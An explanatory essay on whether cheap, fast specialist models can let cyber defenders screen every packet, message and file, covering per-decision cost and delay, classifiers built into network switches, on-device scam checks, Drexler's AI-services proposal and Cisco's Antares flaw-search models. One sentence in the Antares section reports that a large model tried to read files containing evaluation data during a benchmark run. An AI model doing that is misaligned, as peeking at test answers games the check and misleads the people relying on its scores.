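# Small, fast specialist models for defending everywhere at once: cost, speed and coverage

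## What the argument for small models everywhere claims

A specialist model is an AI model trained for one narrow kind of decision, such as whether an email is spam or whether a login comes from the account's owner. Spam filters have worked this way for decades. A general model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can make the same decisions and do thousands of other things, but each answer costs more and usually takes longer. General models can also find and exploit security flaws, so an attacker using one can try far more ways into a system than a human intruder could.

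The argument is that if a small specialist model can judge an item for next to nothing, a defender can afford to check every packet, message and file instead of a sample, leaving even an attacker with a much cleverer model few unwatched places to try. Fort (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, made a version of this argument days after the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted general model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Fort argued that small models were good enough for much of the detection work, so defenders could "deploy cheap models broadly, scanning everything" and make up in coverage what each model lacked in intelligence. Fort's company, AISLE, has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it runs a system that searches for flaws using whichever models suit the job.

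### How a small model reaches a verdict

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. To judge a login, software first represents the hour, country, device and count of failed attempts as numbers. The model combines these with its parameters through successive layers of multiplication and addition, producing a score, such as 0.93, that estimates how likely the login is to be hostile. The operator picks a threshold that turns the score into a decision. The parameters stay fixed while the model is in use, so it learns nothing from the logins it judges until someone retrains it.

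Each pass through a model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. A language model makes a new pass for every word or fragment of a word it writes, so writing a page of reasoning before its verdict takes several hundred passes, while a plain classifier needs one. Small specialists therefore need less computation per pass and fewer passes, and the two reductions multiply.

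Many small models get their skill from large ones through distillation. Engineers collect many examples, run a large model (the teacher) over them, and record its verdicts, preferably as probabilities. They then adjust the parameters of a small model (the student) until its outputs match the teacher's. Probabilities help because a score of 0.6 marks an item as borderline, which the label "hostile" alone would not show. The expensive teacher has to run only once per training example, and the student can then judge billions of items that the teacher never processes. However, the student copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skill, and how closely it matches the teacher on new items depends on the training examples. If those examples included no attacks of a certain kind, nobody knows how the student will score one.

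### Small versus specialist, events versus flaws

Being small and being specialised are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. GPT-OSS-20b, one of the models Fort tested, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, which is tiny by current standards, but it is a general chatbot that can also translate a letter or write a poem. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes language translation as a bounded task, text in and text out, that would still benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering. A translator built that way would be a specialist, but probably a very large one. The distinction matters because the low price comes from being small, while the hope of matching a large model's accuracy comes mostly from being specialised. A cheap chatbot with a security question in its prompt is small but may not be specialised.

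Defenders also use these models for two different jobs. Event screening means judging things as they happen. For example, a mail server may score each message before delivering it. It sees each message only once and has to score it quickly because more are arriving. Flaw search means checking existing code or equipment for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a flaw-search scanner that spends about 60 seconds on each source file. Running on a laptop, it scanned a thousand-file codebase in ten minutes by processing 100 files in parallel. The company tuned it for memory errors in C and C++ by writing instructions into its prompts, without training a new model, so it is a "specialist" only in a loose sense. Just getting usable answers from the small models took what AISLE calls a surprising amount of engineering, a difficulty that a trained classifier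 returning a single score would not have.

A defender who misses a flaw can search again later with a better model, but by then a missed event is over. Flaw search also has a disadvantage, at least for open-source software, because the attacker can download the same code and run the same search.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler's report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is a precursor to the idea of defending with many task-focused systems. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build an ever-growing collection of systems for particular tasks, including building more such systems. Together these could do whatever a general agent could do, without anyone having to build the agent. Much of the debate about advanced AI at the time focused instead on a single agent that improves itself until it outclasses everyone.

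Drexler did not think this removed the danger. Someone could still use the services to build a hostile agent or to do harm directly. The report's remedy is to use the same services for defence first. Teams of AI systems would play attacker and defender in simulations, where the physics could favour the attackers and the designers could give the proposed defences as large an advantage in quantity as they liked. Defenders would then deploy the winning designs before facing a real opponent, watch closely enough to put an upper limit on what untrusted actors could physically do, and keep ample means ready to stop them. Drexler writes that security systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" over the agents they guard against, in intelligence collection and planning as well as in hardware. Most of this concerns physical security. On hacking, Drexler mainly notes that practical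 operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees already exist.

Both this and today's argument rest on the hope that quantity and preparation can beat a clever opponent, but the idea of using small, fast models does not come from Drexler's report. Drexler's security services are superintelligent and lavishly equipped, almost the opposite of a detector that costs next to nothing, and the case for them rests on resources and a head start. The report discusses narrow or compact systems for other reasons. Drexler argues that designing a system to do one task at low cost removes its other abilities, much as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, and that this makes it safer because it has less spare capacity for harmful plans. The report also lists distillation as a way to limit how much information a system holds. On whether humans must hand over control, Drexler grants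 that launching defensive missiles requires machine reaction times but denies that strategy does. The passages closest to the modern economic argument say that the cost of training can be spread over any number of copies, and that those copies can pool what they encounter, so one correction reaches all of them.

Drexler's picture of specialisation is also out of date. *Reframing Superintelligence* came out before large general models dominated the field. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from more than four years later, criticises it for leaving out foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers now adapt to particular uses. The essay's author had got the impression from the report that each task in the economy would have its own model, trained from scratch. With distillation, developers instead train a general model first and then make the specialist from it.

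Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, lists superintelligent anomaly detectors among the defences that Drexler hopes for, but objects that some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have very few past examples to train on. People who work on such problems rely on common sense, which they have because they know a little about thousands of subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler accepts that a system for such work might need a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but maintains that it would still be a service and need not be an agent. That may well be a good defence of Drexler's thesis, which is about agents, but it doesn't help the argument for small models, because a system with broad knowledge of the world is unlikely to be small. The objection has little force for spam, where examples are plentiful, but a lot for attacks that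 nobody has seen before, which an attacker with a strong general model is best placed to invent.

The head start is also doubtful. Drexler argues that powerful defensive services could come before dangerous agents, but this doesn't show that defenders would have enough time to deploy them unopposed.

### One billion events a day

An invented example with round numbers makes the modern argument easier to test. Suppose a large company's systems record one billion events a day (connections, logins, messages, file openings) and that 100 of them are hostile. That is about 11,600 events a second on average, with one hostile event in every ten million. AISLE's 60 seconds per file is fine for a flaw search but would be far too slow here, because almost 700,000 events would be waiting for a verdict at any moment.

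Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a detector does on this network. Recall is the share of hostile events that it catches, so a detector with 90% recall catches 90 of the 100 hostile events and misses 10. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. With 999,999,900 harmless events, even a rate of one in a thousand produces about a million false alarms a day. Accuracy is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99999% of the time, with a recall of zero.

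The operator can trade recall against the false positive rate by moving the detector's threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, will usually catch more attacks and raise more false alarms. A recall figure is therefore of little use without a false positive rate. Fort first reported that small models could spot a serious flaw in a function from the FreeBSD operating system. A reader then gave one of those models the repaired function, and it reported a vulnerability there too. In response, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18, so on this very small sample recall was perfect and the false positive rate was two thirds.

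Of the six models, only GPT-OSS-120b got every run right. The results don't measure how well a trained security specialist would do, since five of the six were general models and the sixth was a general coding model. Fort had also picked out the function for them, and concedes that the prompt probably made them more likely to find something wrong.

### The six premises

The full argument, that small specialists everywhere can leave a well-equipped attacker with too little to work with, depends on six premises.

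1. Each decision is cheap and fast enough to make on every item. On the imaginary network, even a hundredth of a cent per event would come to $100,000 a day.
2. On its one task, the specialist is nearly as good as a large general model.
3. The specialist's errors stay manageable at that volume. Each flag needs a response from a person or a further system, and each needless block interrupts somebody's work.
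4. Wide coverage leaves an attacker with a general model too few openings. Coverage here means the share of all possible points of attack that the defender checks, weighted by the chance that the check catches an attack there.
5. A way past one detector is not a way past all of them. If a thousand companies run copies of the same model, an attacker who finds an input that fools it can reuse that input a thousand times.
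6. The verdict comes soon enough to change the outcome. An alert that arrives after the stolen files have left the building is of use mainly to investigators.

Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. For example, the claim that a defender on a fixed budget will detect more attacks by checking everything cheaply than by checking a sample expensively needs only the premises about cost (1) and manageable errors (3). It holds even if the specialist is much worse than the large model. Suppose there are 100 hostile events a day and the budget allows the large model to check a random 1% of all events, with a recall of 99%. It will catch about one hostile event a day, while a specialist that checks everything with a recall of only 60% will catch 60. The specialist's advantage shrinks if the defender can tell which events the large model should check, and near-equal accuracy (2) becomes essential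 once the budget allows the large model to check everything too.

Timing matters when the goal is to stop attacks rather than count them (6). Event screening can require a verdict within a fraction of a second. Flaw search allows more time, because the owner only has to repair the flaw before somebody exploits it, so a scanner that takes all night may be fast enough. Price and accuracy still matter for flaw search, but speed hardly does.

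The claim that the attacker finds too few openings depends on all six premises. It also requires more than the second premise states, because "nearly as good as a large general model" is a relative standard. If the best large model catches 60 of the 100 hostile events, a specialist that catches 59 meets the standard, but 41 attacks a day still get through.

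## What one decision costs and how long it takes

Whether a defender can judge every item depends on how much each decision costs and how long it takes. Both usually grow with model size, but for different reasons, and engineers can often reduce one without reducing the other.

### Why size sets price and delay

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token it reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter in use, so the total work is roughly:

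operations ≈ 2 × parameters in use × tokens

A model with one billion parameters needs about a trillion operations to read a 500-token email, and one with 100 billion needs about 100 trillion. These estimates leave out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which is small for an email but large for a whole book.

The price of a decision depends on how much computation it takes. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a chip rents for $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second. With the small model, it can process 400 emails a second, which costs about $2 per million emails. With the large model, it can process four a second, which costs about $200 per million.

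Delay has a different bottleneck. To write one token, the chip has to fetch all the parameters in use, which engineers call the weights, from its memory. When it serves one user at a time, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so:

time per token ≈ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

At a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second, a chip takes about 0.3 milliseconds to load 1 GB of weights and about 33 milliseconds to load 100 GB, and it loads them again for each token the model writes. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning before the verdict therefore takes the small model 0.07 seconds and the large one almost seven. Reading the email is faster per token than writing because the chip can apply each parameter it fetches to the whole email at once.

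Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the weights four times smaller, and so quicker to fetch. Splitting a 100 GB model across eight chips brings the time per token down towards 4 milliseconds, plus the time the chips spend exchanging results, but the operator has to rent all eight. Batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them to write the next token for, say, 64 users, makes each token much cheaper. Because batching doesn't make any single user's answer arrive sooner, and may delay it a little while the batch fills, a low price per token is poor evidence of a fast answer.

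Batching raises throughput, the number of decisions completed per second, without lowering latency, the wait for any one decision. In queueing theory, the number of items in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each item takes. The imaginary network with a billion events a day receives about 11,600 events per second, so a model that takes 24 milliseconds per event has about 280 in progress at any moment. An operator with enough hardware to process 280 events at once will keep up, though each event still takes 24 milliseconds.

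### What small classifiers cost in practice

The formulas give lower limits, which very small models often far exceed. *Taurus* (Swamy, Rucker and colleagues, 2022) timed a tiny neural network for spotting anomalous traffic, whose largest layer has 12 units. One decision took 0.67 milliseconds on an ordinary server processor, 1.15 on a graphics chip (GPU) and 3.51 on one of Google's AI accelerators. Nearly all of that was setup time, so the accelerator was slowest even though it is built for the heaviest arithmetic.

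The best cost figures for small text classifiers come from work on chatbots. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) timed models that screen prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules. They calculated the cost of each verdict by multiplying the rental price of a cloud machine by the time the verdict took. The last column applies their figures to the billion-event network.

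| Classifier | Hardware | Delay | Price per million | Price of a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word counts | Processor | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | $170 |
| LightGBM, a large set of decision trees | Processor | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | $2,770 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | $6,800 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | GPU | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | $7,680 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | $13,540 |

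LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba but costs less than half as much, because a machine without a GPU rents for a fifth of the price. A small model can still be slow if the hardware or software doesn't suit it. Gemma has about 15 times as many parameters as Mamba but takes only twice as long. By the formulas, Mamba should finish in well under a millisecond, so most of its 24 milliseconds must be overhead. On a CPU, the same Mamba model took 1.7 seconds, which would be too slow for most live traffic.

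The dollar figures are accurate only to within a small multiple. Majhi and colleagues ran their timings on a 32-core server and a top-end GPU but used rental prices for smaller, cheaper machines, which makes the costs look too low. However, they also assumed that a machine handles one prompt at a time, and batching would cut the GPU costs considerably. Even at ten times these prices, a plain classifier could judge a billion short texts a day for an amount that many companies would consider small.

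### How long a defender can wait

A packet can't be delayed for long, but a proposed change to a program can wait overnight. The time budgets below are rough judgements, and the token counts come from the memory formula, assuming a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes a second.

| Item | Rough budget | Tokens from a 1 GB model | Tokens from a 100 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet passing through a switch | 1 microsecond | 0 | 0 |
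| Web request | 50 milliseconds | 150 | 1 |
| File about to run | 1 second | 3,000 | 30 |
| Live phone call | 5 seconds | 15,000 | 150 |
| Code change | 10 minutes | 1.8 million | 18,000 |

The packet budget is based on the microsecond or so that a data-centre switch already takes to forward a packet. People start to notice a web page lagging at around a tenth of a second, and a security filter can use only part of that time. Users will tolerate a routine delay of about a second for files, though Microsoft's Defender antivirus can hold a suspicious file for ten seconds while a cloud service examines it. A phone scammer usually needs several minutes to talk somebody into a transfer, so a warning is still useful a few seconds after the phrase that reveals the scam. Programmers already wait minutes for automated tests, so a security check on their code can take minutes too.

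The large model is too slow for a web request, even if it answers yes or no with a single token, because it has to read the request first. At one byte per parameter, its 100 GB of weights hold 100 billion parameters, and reading 500 tokens takes 250 milliseconds on the invented chip above, five times the budget. The 1 GB model takes 2.5 milliseconds. A language model's small size therefore makes the most difference for web requests, since both models are fast enough for a code change and neither is fast enough for a packet.

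### One packet every 6.7 nanoseconds

The smallest Ethernet frame is 64 bytes, and the preamble and gap that go with each frame take up another 20 bytes' worth of time on the wire, for a total of 672 bits. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can therefore carry about 149 million of these frames a second, or one every 6.7 nanoseconds. Most real packets are larger and arrive less often, but an attacker can flood a link with tiny ones, so equipment advertised as working at line rate has to handle them.

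A 3 GHz processor core completes about 20 steps in 6.7 nanoseconds, while a single fetch from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds. Spreading the packets over a hundred cores would raise the limit to only about 2,000 steps per packet.

Network chips process packets in a pipeline, like cars on an assembly line. A factory may need a day to build each car and still finish one every minute, because hundreds of cars are on the line at once. A check can therefore take much longer than 6.7 nanoseconds, as long as no single stage does. The neural-network circuit that Swamy and colleagues designed takes 221 nanoseconds to judge a packet but accepts a new one every nanosecond, so it holds about 221 packets at any time. The check delays each packet slightly but doesn't slow the link.

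A switch chip can run at full speed only if each packet passes through it once. *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (Singh, Acharya and Kwon, 2025) describes systems that need more than one pass. To search a packet's contents for a forbidden phrase, for example, some systems send a copy through the chip repeatedly and trim one byte off it each time. Every extra pass takes a slot that a new packet could have used. A switch that performed AES encryption with repeated passes managed about 11 gigabits a second, on a class of chip that normally forwards terabits a second.

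Making the decision elsewhere doesn't help much either, because the switch will usually have forwarded the packet before the answer comes back. A round trip from the switch chip to the processor in the same box takes about 900 nanoseconds. Swamy and colleagues calculate that a 12.8-terabit switch would forward about 12,000 packets of 128 bytes in that time.

### Turning a decision tree into lookup tables

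A programmable switch lets its owner choose which parts of a packet the chip reads and what it does with them. Each packet passes through a fixed series of stages, and each stage looks up values in a table and carries out the simple action listed in the matching row. A Tofino 2, the Intel chip that much of this research uses, has 20 stages per pipeline, each with 10 megabits of ordinary memory and half a megabit of memory that can match patterns and ranges. The chip can add, compare and shift bits, but it can't multiply, divide or handle fractions.

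Decision trees suit such a chip because they need no multiplication. A tree is a series of questions with two possible answers, such as whether the packet is longer than 1,000 bytes, and each path through them ends in a label. The layout in Zhu, Chen and Kim (2025), in *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification*, gives each layer of questions its own stage. Take an invented tree with two layers:

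1. The chip reads the packet's length, 1,400 bytes, and looks up how many packets the sender has sent in the last second, say 80.
2. In the table for the top layer, 1,400 falls in the row "more than 1,000 bytes". The action in that row writes a 1 into a short code that travels with the packet.
3. The table for the next layer matches on that code as well as the packet count. The row "code 1, more than 50 packets" adds another 1.
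4. A final table translates the code 11 into "hostile", and the switch drops the packet.

A random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, works the same way but uses one more table to count the votes. *pForest* (2019), an early version, gave each tree its own table at every level so the trees could run in parallel.

Space is the main constraint. A designer can fit a deep tree into fewer stages by listing combinations of answers in advance, but the lists quickly become enormous. Zhu and colleagues report that an earlier system, IIsy, would need more than 300 billion table entries for one tree with only ten features. *IIsy* (2022) advises designers to decide how much accuracy they will give up to make a model fit. The layered design handles up to 60 features and trees 32 levels deep, partly by spreading a tree over several switches. Its limitation for defence is that it speeds up classification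 but doesn't collect the features from passing traffic, which is often the harder job. Instead, a client sends the features in specially formatted query packets.

Programmable network cards, which sit in servers and contain small processors of their own, are more flexible but slow down sharply when a model outgrows the processor's cache. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (2026) gives the example of a card whose fast processor has a 1.5 MB cache. The top few levels of a forest take up only kilobytes and fit easily, but full trees run to megabytes, and the rate drops by a factor of 25 once they no longer fit. The remedy is to keep the top levels in the cache and use slower memory only for packets that those levels can't classify. This works as long as few packets need the slower memory, and that number depends on the accuracy the operator demands.

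### Neural networks inside the switch

Neural networks rely on multiplication, so they need either extra circuits or a way to avoid it. Taurus, the design by Swamy and colleagues, adds a grid of small calculating units, with memory between them, in the middle of the switch's pipeline. The ordinary tables before the grid turn packet headers into numbers. Each unit multiplies up to 16 of these by their weights at once and adds up the products, and further units do the same for the following layers. The tables after the grid turn the final score into an action, such as dropping the packet. The calculations use 8-bit whole numbers, and the weights stay on the chip because fetching them from outside would take too long.

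The complete grid would add 3.8% to the area of a switch chip. Swamy and colleagues got this figure and the 221 nanoseconds from design software, since nobody had manufactured the chip. They also built a working prototype from a Tofino switch and an FPGA (a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture) and sent it traffic at 5 gigabits a second. It caught 58.2% of the anomalous packets. For comparison, they had the switch send samples to a server, which ran the model and installed blocking rules. The whole loop took 34 to 512 milliseconds and caught 2.6% of the anomalous packets at its best setting. Sending more samples made things worse because the server fell behind.

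The paper describes this as detecting two orders of magnitude more events, but the improvement is about 23-fold against the server's best setting. The 58.2% detection rate is exactly what the model's accuracy allows. Moving the model into the switch made its verdicts arrive in time, but the other 42% of anomalous packets still got through. The traffic was synthetic, generated from NSL-KDD, a research dataset derived from data for a 1999 competition.

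Later systems fit far bigger networks onto hardware that people could buy. *Pegasus* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids multiplication by working out the answers beforehand. It cuts the input into small pieces and sorts each piece into a group of similar values, because storing an answer for every possible input is impractical. Two 8-bit numbers already have 65,536 combinations, and each further bit doubles the total. The switch looks up the stored answer for the middle of each piece's group and adds these answers together. In one worked example, the switch applies 0.4x + 1 to each number in the pair (3, 7). The nearest stored pair is (2, 7.5), so it returns (1.8, 4) instead of the exact (2.2, 3.8).

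These errors matter little. On average, the networks were about one percentage point less accurate on the switch than at full precision on a server. Zhang and colleagues put the switch's throughput at 600 times that of four GPUs, though they call the figure idealised. Their largest network uses 60 raw bytes from each packet. On three public datasets it scored between 0.938 and 0.997 on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. An earlier design that ran a decision tree on a switch scored between 0.75 and 0.87.

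However, those datasets cover sorting ordinary traffic, such as telling one file-sharing program from another. *Pegasus* comes closest to attack detection with a neural network that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. It ranked attack traffic above normal traffic between 89% and 99% of the time, averaged over several attacks it had never seen. The test traffic was one part attack to four parts normal, whereas on the imaginary network one event in ten million is hostile. The method also can't run transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, because they don't fit.

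*FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts an FPGA on the same circuit board as the switch chip and runs the neural network there. Each inference takes 1.2 microseconds, compared with more than a millisecond on a server. The FPGA can't keep up with the switch, so the switch sends it only a sample of the traffic. In one scenario, the network carries a billion packets a second and the FPGA accepts 75 million, or 7.5%. Until the neural network classifies a connection, a simple decision tree on the switch classifies it provisionally. In simulations at the largest scale, the F1 score fell by about 13%.

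In *FENIX*, Gao and colleagues report a headline F1 of 0.907 for labelling individual packets from malware and ordinary programs. But the precision and recall they give for each of the 12 kinds of traffic work out to an average F1 of about 0.82, which would put the system behind one of the rivals it is supposed to beat. It recognised only 34% of the packets from Geodo, a banking trojan. The scores for whole connections, 0.887 and 0.901 for two versions, are consistent with the detailed results. The server-based system scored 0.914 on the same task, so the FPGA is faster there but not more accurate.

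*NetNN* (Razavi, Davari Fard and colleagues, 2024) spreads a neural network over several switches, with one layer on each. It reports detecting covert channels, which hide one kind of traffic inside another, with 83% accuracy on single packets and 99% on whole connections. The network ran only in a software emulator, which can't measure delay. The 99% comes from a dataset of only 1,000 connections, and the network's input included a number identifying the connection, so it may have partly memorised its examples. *Quark* (2025) reports running a convolutional network entirely on one programmable device at line rate, with a delay of microseconds.

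Many verdicts need more than one packet, and none of these circuits can remove the wait for the later ones. *NetNN* needed at least four packets from a connection to reach 90% accuracy and at least eight to pass 95%. *immUNITY* (2026), which uses a decision tree on a network card to clear harmless connections, waits for the third packet because the first two generally contain too little information. It then recognises 98% of the harmless connections, and 93% of those it clears are harmless. If packets arrive 20 milliseconds apart, even the fastest chip can't give a verdict that needs eight of them until 140 milliseconds after the first, and an attack that fits into one or two packets is over by then.

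Price is hardly an obstacle at this level. Singh and colleagues put an industrial-scale programmable switch at $5,000 to $10,000, compared with $1 million to $10 million for the dedicated equipment that filters out flooding attacks. A $10,000 switch that checks 149 million packets a second for three years costs less than a trillionth of a dollar per packet, excluding electricity. Supply is a bigger worry, because Intel has discontinued the Tofino line that Taurus, *Pegasus* and *FENIX* were all tested on. Gao and colleagues point to other makers, including Broadcom, which has built neural traffic analysis into a switch chip, but they concede that outsiders have limited ability to program such features.

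### Checking on the user's own device

Most modern traffic is encrypted when it passes through a switch, so the switch can measure the size and timing of packets but can't read their contents. The phone or laptop at the end of the connection decrypts the traffic to display it, so a model running there can examine a web page as the user sees it or the words of a call as the user hears them. It can also check files from a USB stick, which never cross the company's network.

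Google added such a check to its Chrome browser in 2025. Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer, looks for fake technical-support pages, which typically freeze the screen and display a phone number to call. Google's engineers said that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so a central service that visits pages on a schedule may miss it entirely. Some of these sites also show a harmless page to Google's scanners and the scam to everyone else. Checking in the browser avoids both problems because the model examines the page the user receives, when the user visits it.

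Although the language model costs Google nothing to run, Chrome runs it only after a trigger, such as a page trying to take control of the keyboard, and limits how much of the graphics chip it may use. The model picks out signals, such as what the page seems designed to get from the visitor, and Chrome sends these to Google's servers for the final verdict. At launch, the check covered only desktop users who had switched on Chrome's enhanced protection.

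The memory formula suggests why. Google said the larger of the original Gemini Nano models had 3.25 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or about 1.6 GB. A good phone reads perhaps 60 GB a second from memory, a fiftieth of the data-centre chip's rate, so each token takes about 27 milliseconds. A 20-token answer takes over half a second, plus the time to read the page. That is fine for one suspicious page or for a phone call, and Google uses the same family of models on recent Pixel phones to warn people that a caller sounds like a scammer. Checking every page this way would drain the battery.

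Antivirus programs have divided the work in a similar way for years. Microsoft's Defender runs small models on the computer itself, which classify most files within milliseconds, and queries its cloud service about the rest.

Local checking helps privacy, particularly with phone calls, because the audio can stay on the phone. Users also supply the processor and electricity, so the operator's computing bill barely grows with the number of users, though people with old or cheap phones go without this protection. But the operator is giving a copy of the model to anyone who wants to study it, including attackers, which matters when every copy has the same weaknesses.

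### A billion decisions a day, and falling prices

Judging a billion events a day costs $1,000 a day at a millionth of a dollar per decision, a price within the range that Majhi and colleagues found for plain classifiers. The same volume costs $2 million a day at $0.002 per decision, and $280 million a day, or about $100 billion a year, at $0.28. The two higher prices come from published results for Antares, a specialist model that the next section describes.

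A budget of $1,000 a day buys a verdict on every event at the lowest price, on one event in 2,000 at the middle price, and on fewer than 3,600 events at the highest. The cost premise therefore holds for simple classifiers on short inputs, but fails by a wide margin for any model that costs a tenth of a cent or more per decision. An operator can still use an expensive model on the few events that a cheap one picks out. This arrangement is called a cascade, and it has its own problems.

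But prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That 750-fold drop is much faster than the average. Other estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

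If the 13-fold rate continued and applied to security work, a $0.28 decision would cost about two cents after one year and less than $0.002 after two. It would take almost five years to reach a millionth of a dollar, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. The calculation also holds skill constant, so it only estimates when today's large model will become cheap enough to run everywhere. By then attackers will have better models and pay lower prices too.

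Cheaper models help most where money, rather than time, limits how much a company can check. A company that can wait ten minutes for a check on each code change, but can afford to check only the important ones, will be able to check them all. The same applies to files and recorded calls.

Lower costs help web requests only if they come from smaller models, which are also faster. Savings from batching, cheaper electricity or thinner profit margins don't reduce the delay. The delay from distance also remains, since light in a glass fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to reach a data centre 1,000 km away and return, a fifth of the time budget for a web request. Running the model locally avoids this delay, and Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This applies to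 desktop computers with a good card, not to phones.

Falling prices make almost no difference to packet inspection, because each verdict already costs almost nothing. The defender is limited instead by the chip's memory, encryption and the number of packets a model must see before it can reach a verdict. The time available for each packet is also shrinking as networks speed up. On a 400-gigabit link, the smallest frames arrive every 1.7 nanoseconds.

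## Whether a small specialist can match a large general model

Low prices help a defender only if the cheap model's verdicts are good enough to use. The second premise is that a small specialist is nearly as good at its one task as a large general model. The most direct tests come from flaw search, where several teams have compared the answers of small and large models on the same code.

### How Cisco trained Antares

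In August 2026, the network equipment maker Cisco released Antares, a family of language models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models do only vulnerability localisation, which means searching a codebase for the files that contain a given type of flaw. Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues built them from small general models in IBM's Granite family, which scored almost zero on this task before further training (*Antares*, 2026).

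In the first stage of training, the models learned to reproduce worked examples. About 72% of these were reasoning about security, 13% were general research and 15% were recorded searches through code. GPT-OSS-120b wrote the reasoning and research examples, so this stage was partly distillation.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model made several complete attempts to find a known flaw in a real codebase, and a program scored each one, mainly by comparing the files the model had named with the correct ones. Training then made the choices in the better attempts more likely. Each stage needed only one machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

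Practice changed how the models searched. Before it, all three spent more than half their commands reading files. After it, the two smaller models used almost 90% of their commands for text searches and named more files per task, which partly makes up for their poor judgment of what they find. The largest still used over a third of its commands for reading and named fewer than two files per task on average.

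The student models ended up much better at this task than their teacher, GPT-OSS-120b, which scores 0.069 on Cisco's test. Antares-3B scored 0.198 after the first stage of training and 0.223 after the second. Copying the teacher's answers could hardly have produced that gain, so most of it probably comes from the recorded searches and from training on problems with checkable answers.

### What a score of 0.223 means

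*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), from a largely overlapping Cisco team, tests models on 500 real flaws from 290 public codebases. Each model gets only a general description of a weakness category, such as failing to clean up user input before putting it in a web page. It can run up to 15 commands to list, search and read files, and then has to name the flawed ones. The correct answer is the set of program files that the developers changed when they fixed the flaw, typically about three.

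The score is F1 applied to files, where precision is the share of named files that are correct and recall is the share of correct files that the model named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, in one task, two files in the Python library fickling are flawed. GPT-5.5, a large general model from OpenAI, named one of them and a neighbouring file that was not flawed, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.5. Antares-3B named only the two flawed files, so its F1 was 1. A model that names no correct file scores 0, and the final score is the average over all 500 tasks.

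Priyanshu and colleagues also ran every model on the same codebases after the developers had fixed the flaw, where the right answer is to name no files. The last column gives the share of fixed codebases for which each model named none.

| Model | Parameters | File F1 | Names nothing after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Undisclosed | 0.229 | 28% |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 | 3% |
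| GPT-5.5, default effort | Undisclosed | 0.221 | 19% |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 | 58% |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 | 1% |
| Best rule-based scanner | None | 0.086 | 91% |

Antares-3B and GPT-5.5 are effectively tied at finding flaws, and Antares-3B beats GLM-5.2, a general model about 250 times its size. The second premise therefore holds on this test as a claim about relative performance.

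But both scores are low. On an average task, about 30% of the files that Antares-3B flags are correct, and it finds about 22% of the files it should. On 38% of the tasks, none of the 27 models in the comparison flagged a correct file. The scores probably understate the models' ability a little, because developers often change extra files while fixing a flaw, and a large codebase may contain other flaws of the same type, which count as wrong answers if a model finds them. Even so, a defender who relied on Antares-3B would miss most of these flaws.

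The tie also depends on the test conditions. Every model used the same simple software and could run at most 15 commands, the setup Antares had trained with. When Vijay and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, work in its own coding tool with no command limit, it scored 0.284. That run cost $1,658, and they had to repeat 12 of the tasks because the model had tried to read files containing evaluation data. Tuning the prompts and settings for Antares-3B and allowing it 25 commands raised its score only to 0.235. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests.

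Some large models may also have scored badly because of caution rather than lack of skill. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from GPT-5's safety training, which makes it less likely to help with security work.

### 28 seconds per task, not two

Antares-3B got through all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes on one rented GPU, for less than $1. GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. These prices aren't quite comparable, since the first covers only GPU rental and the second is what OpenAI charges customers. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download and host, cost $12.50 through a commercial service.

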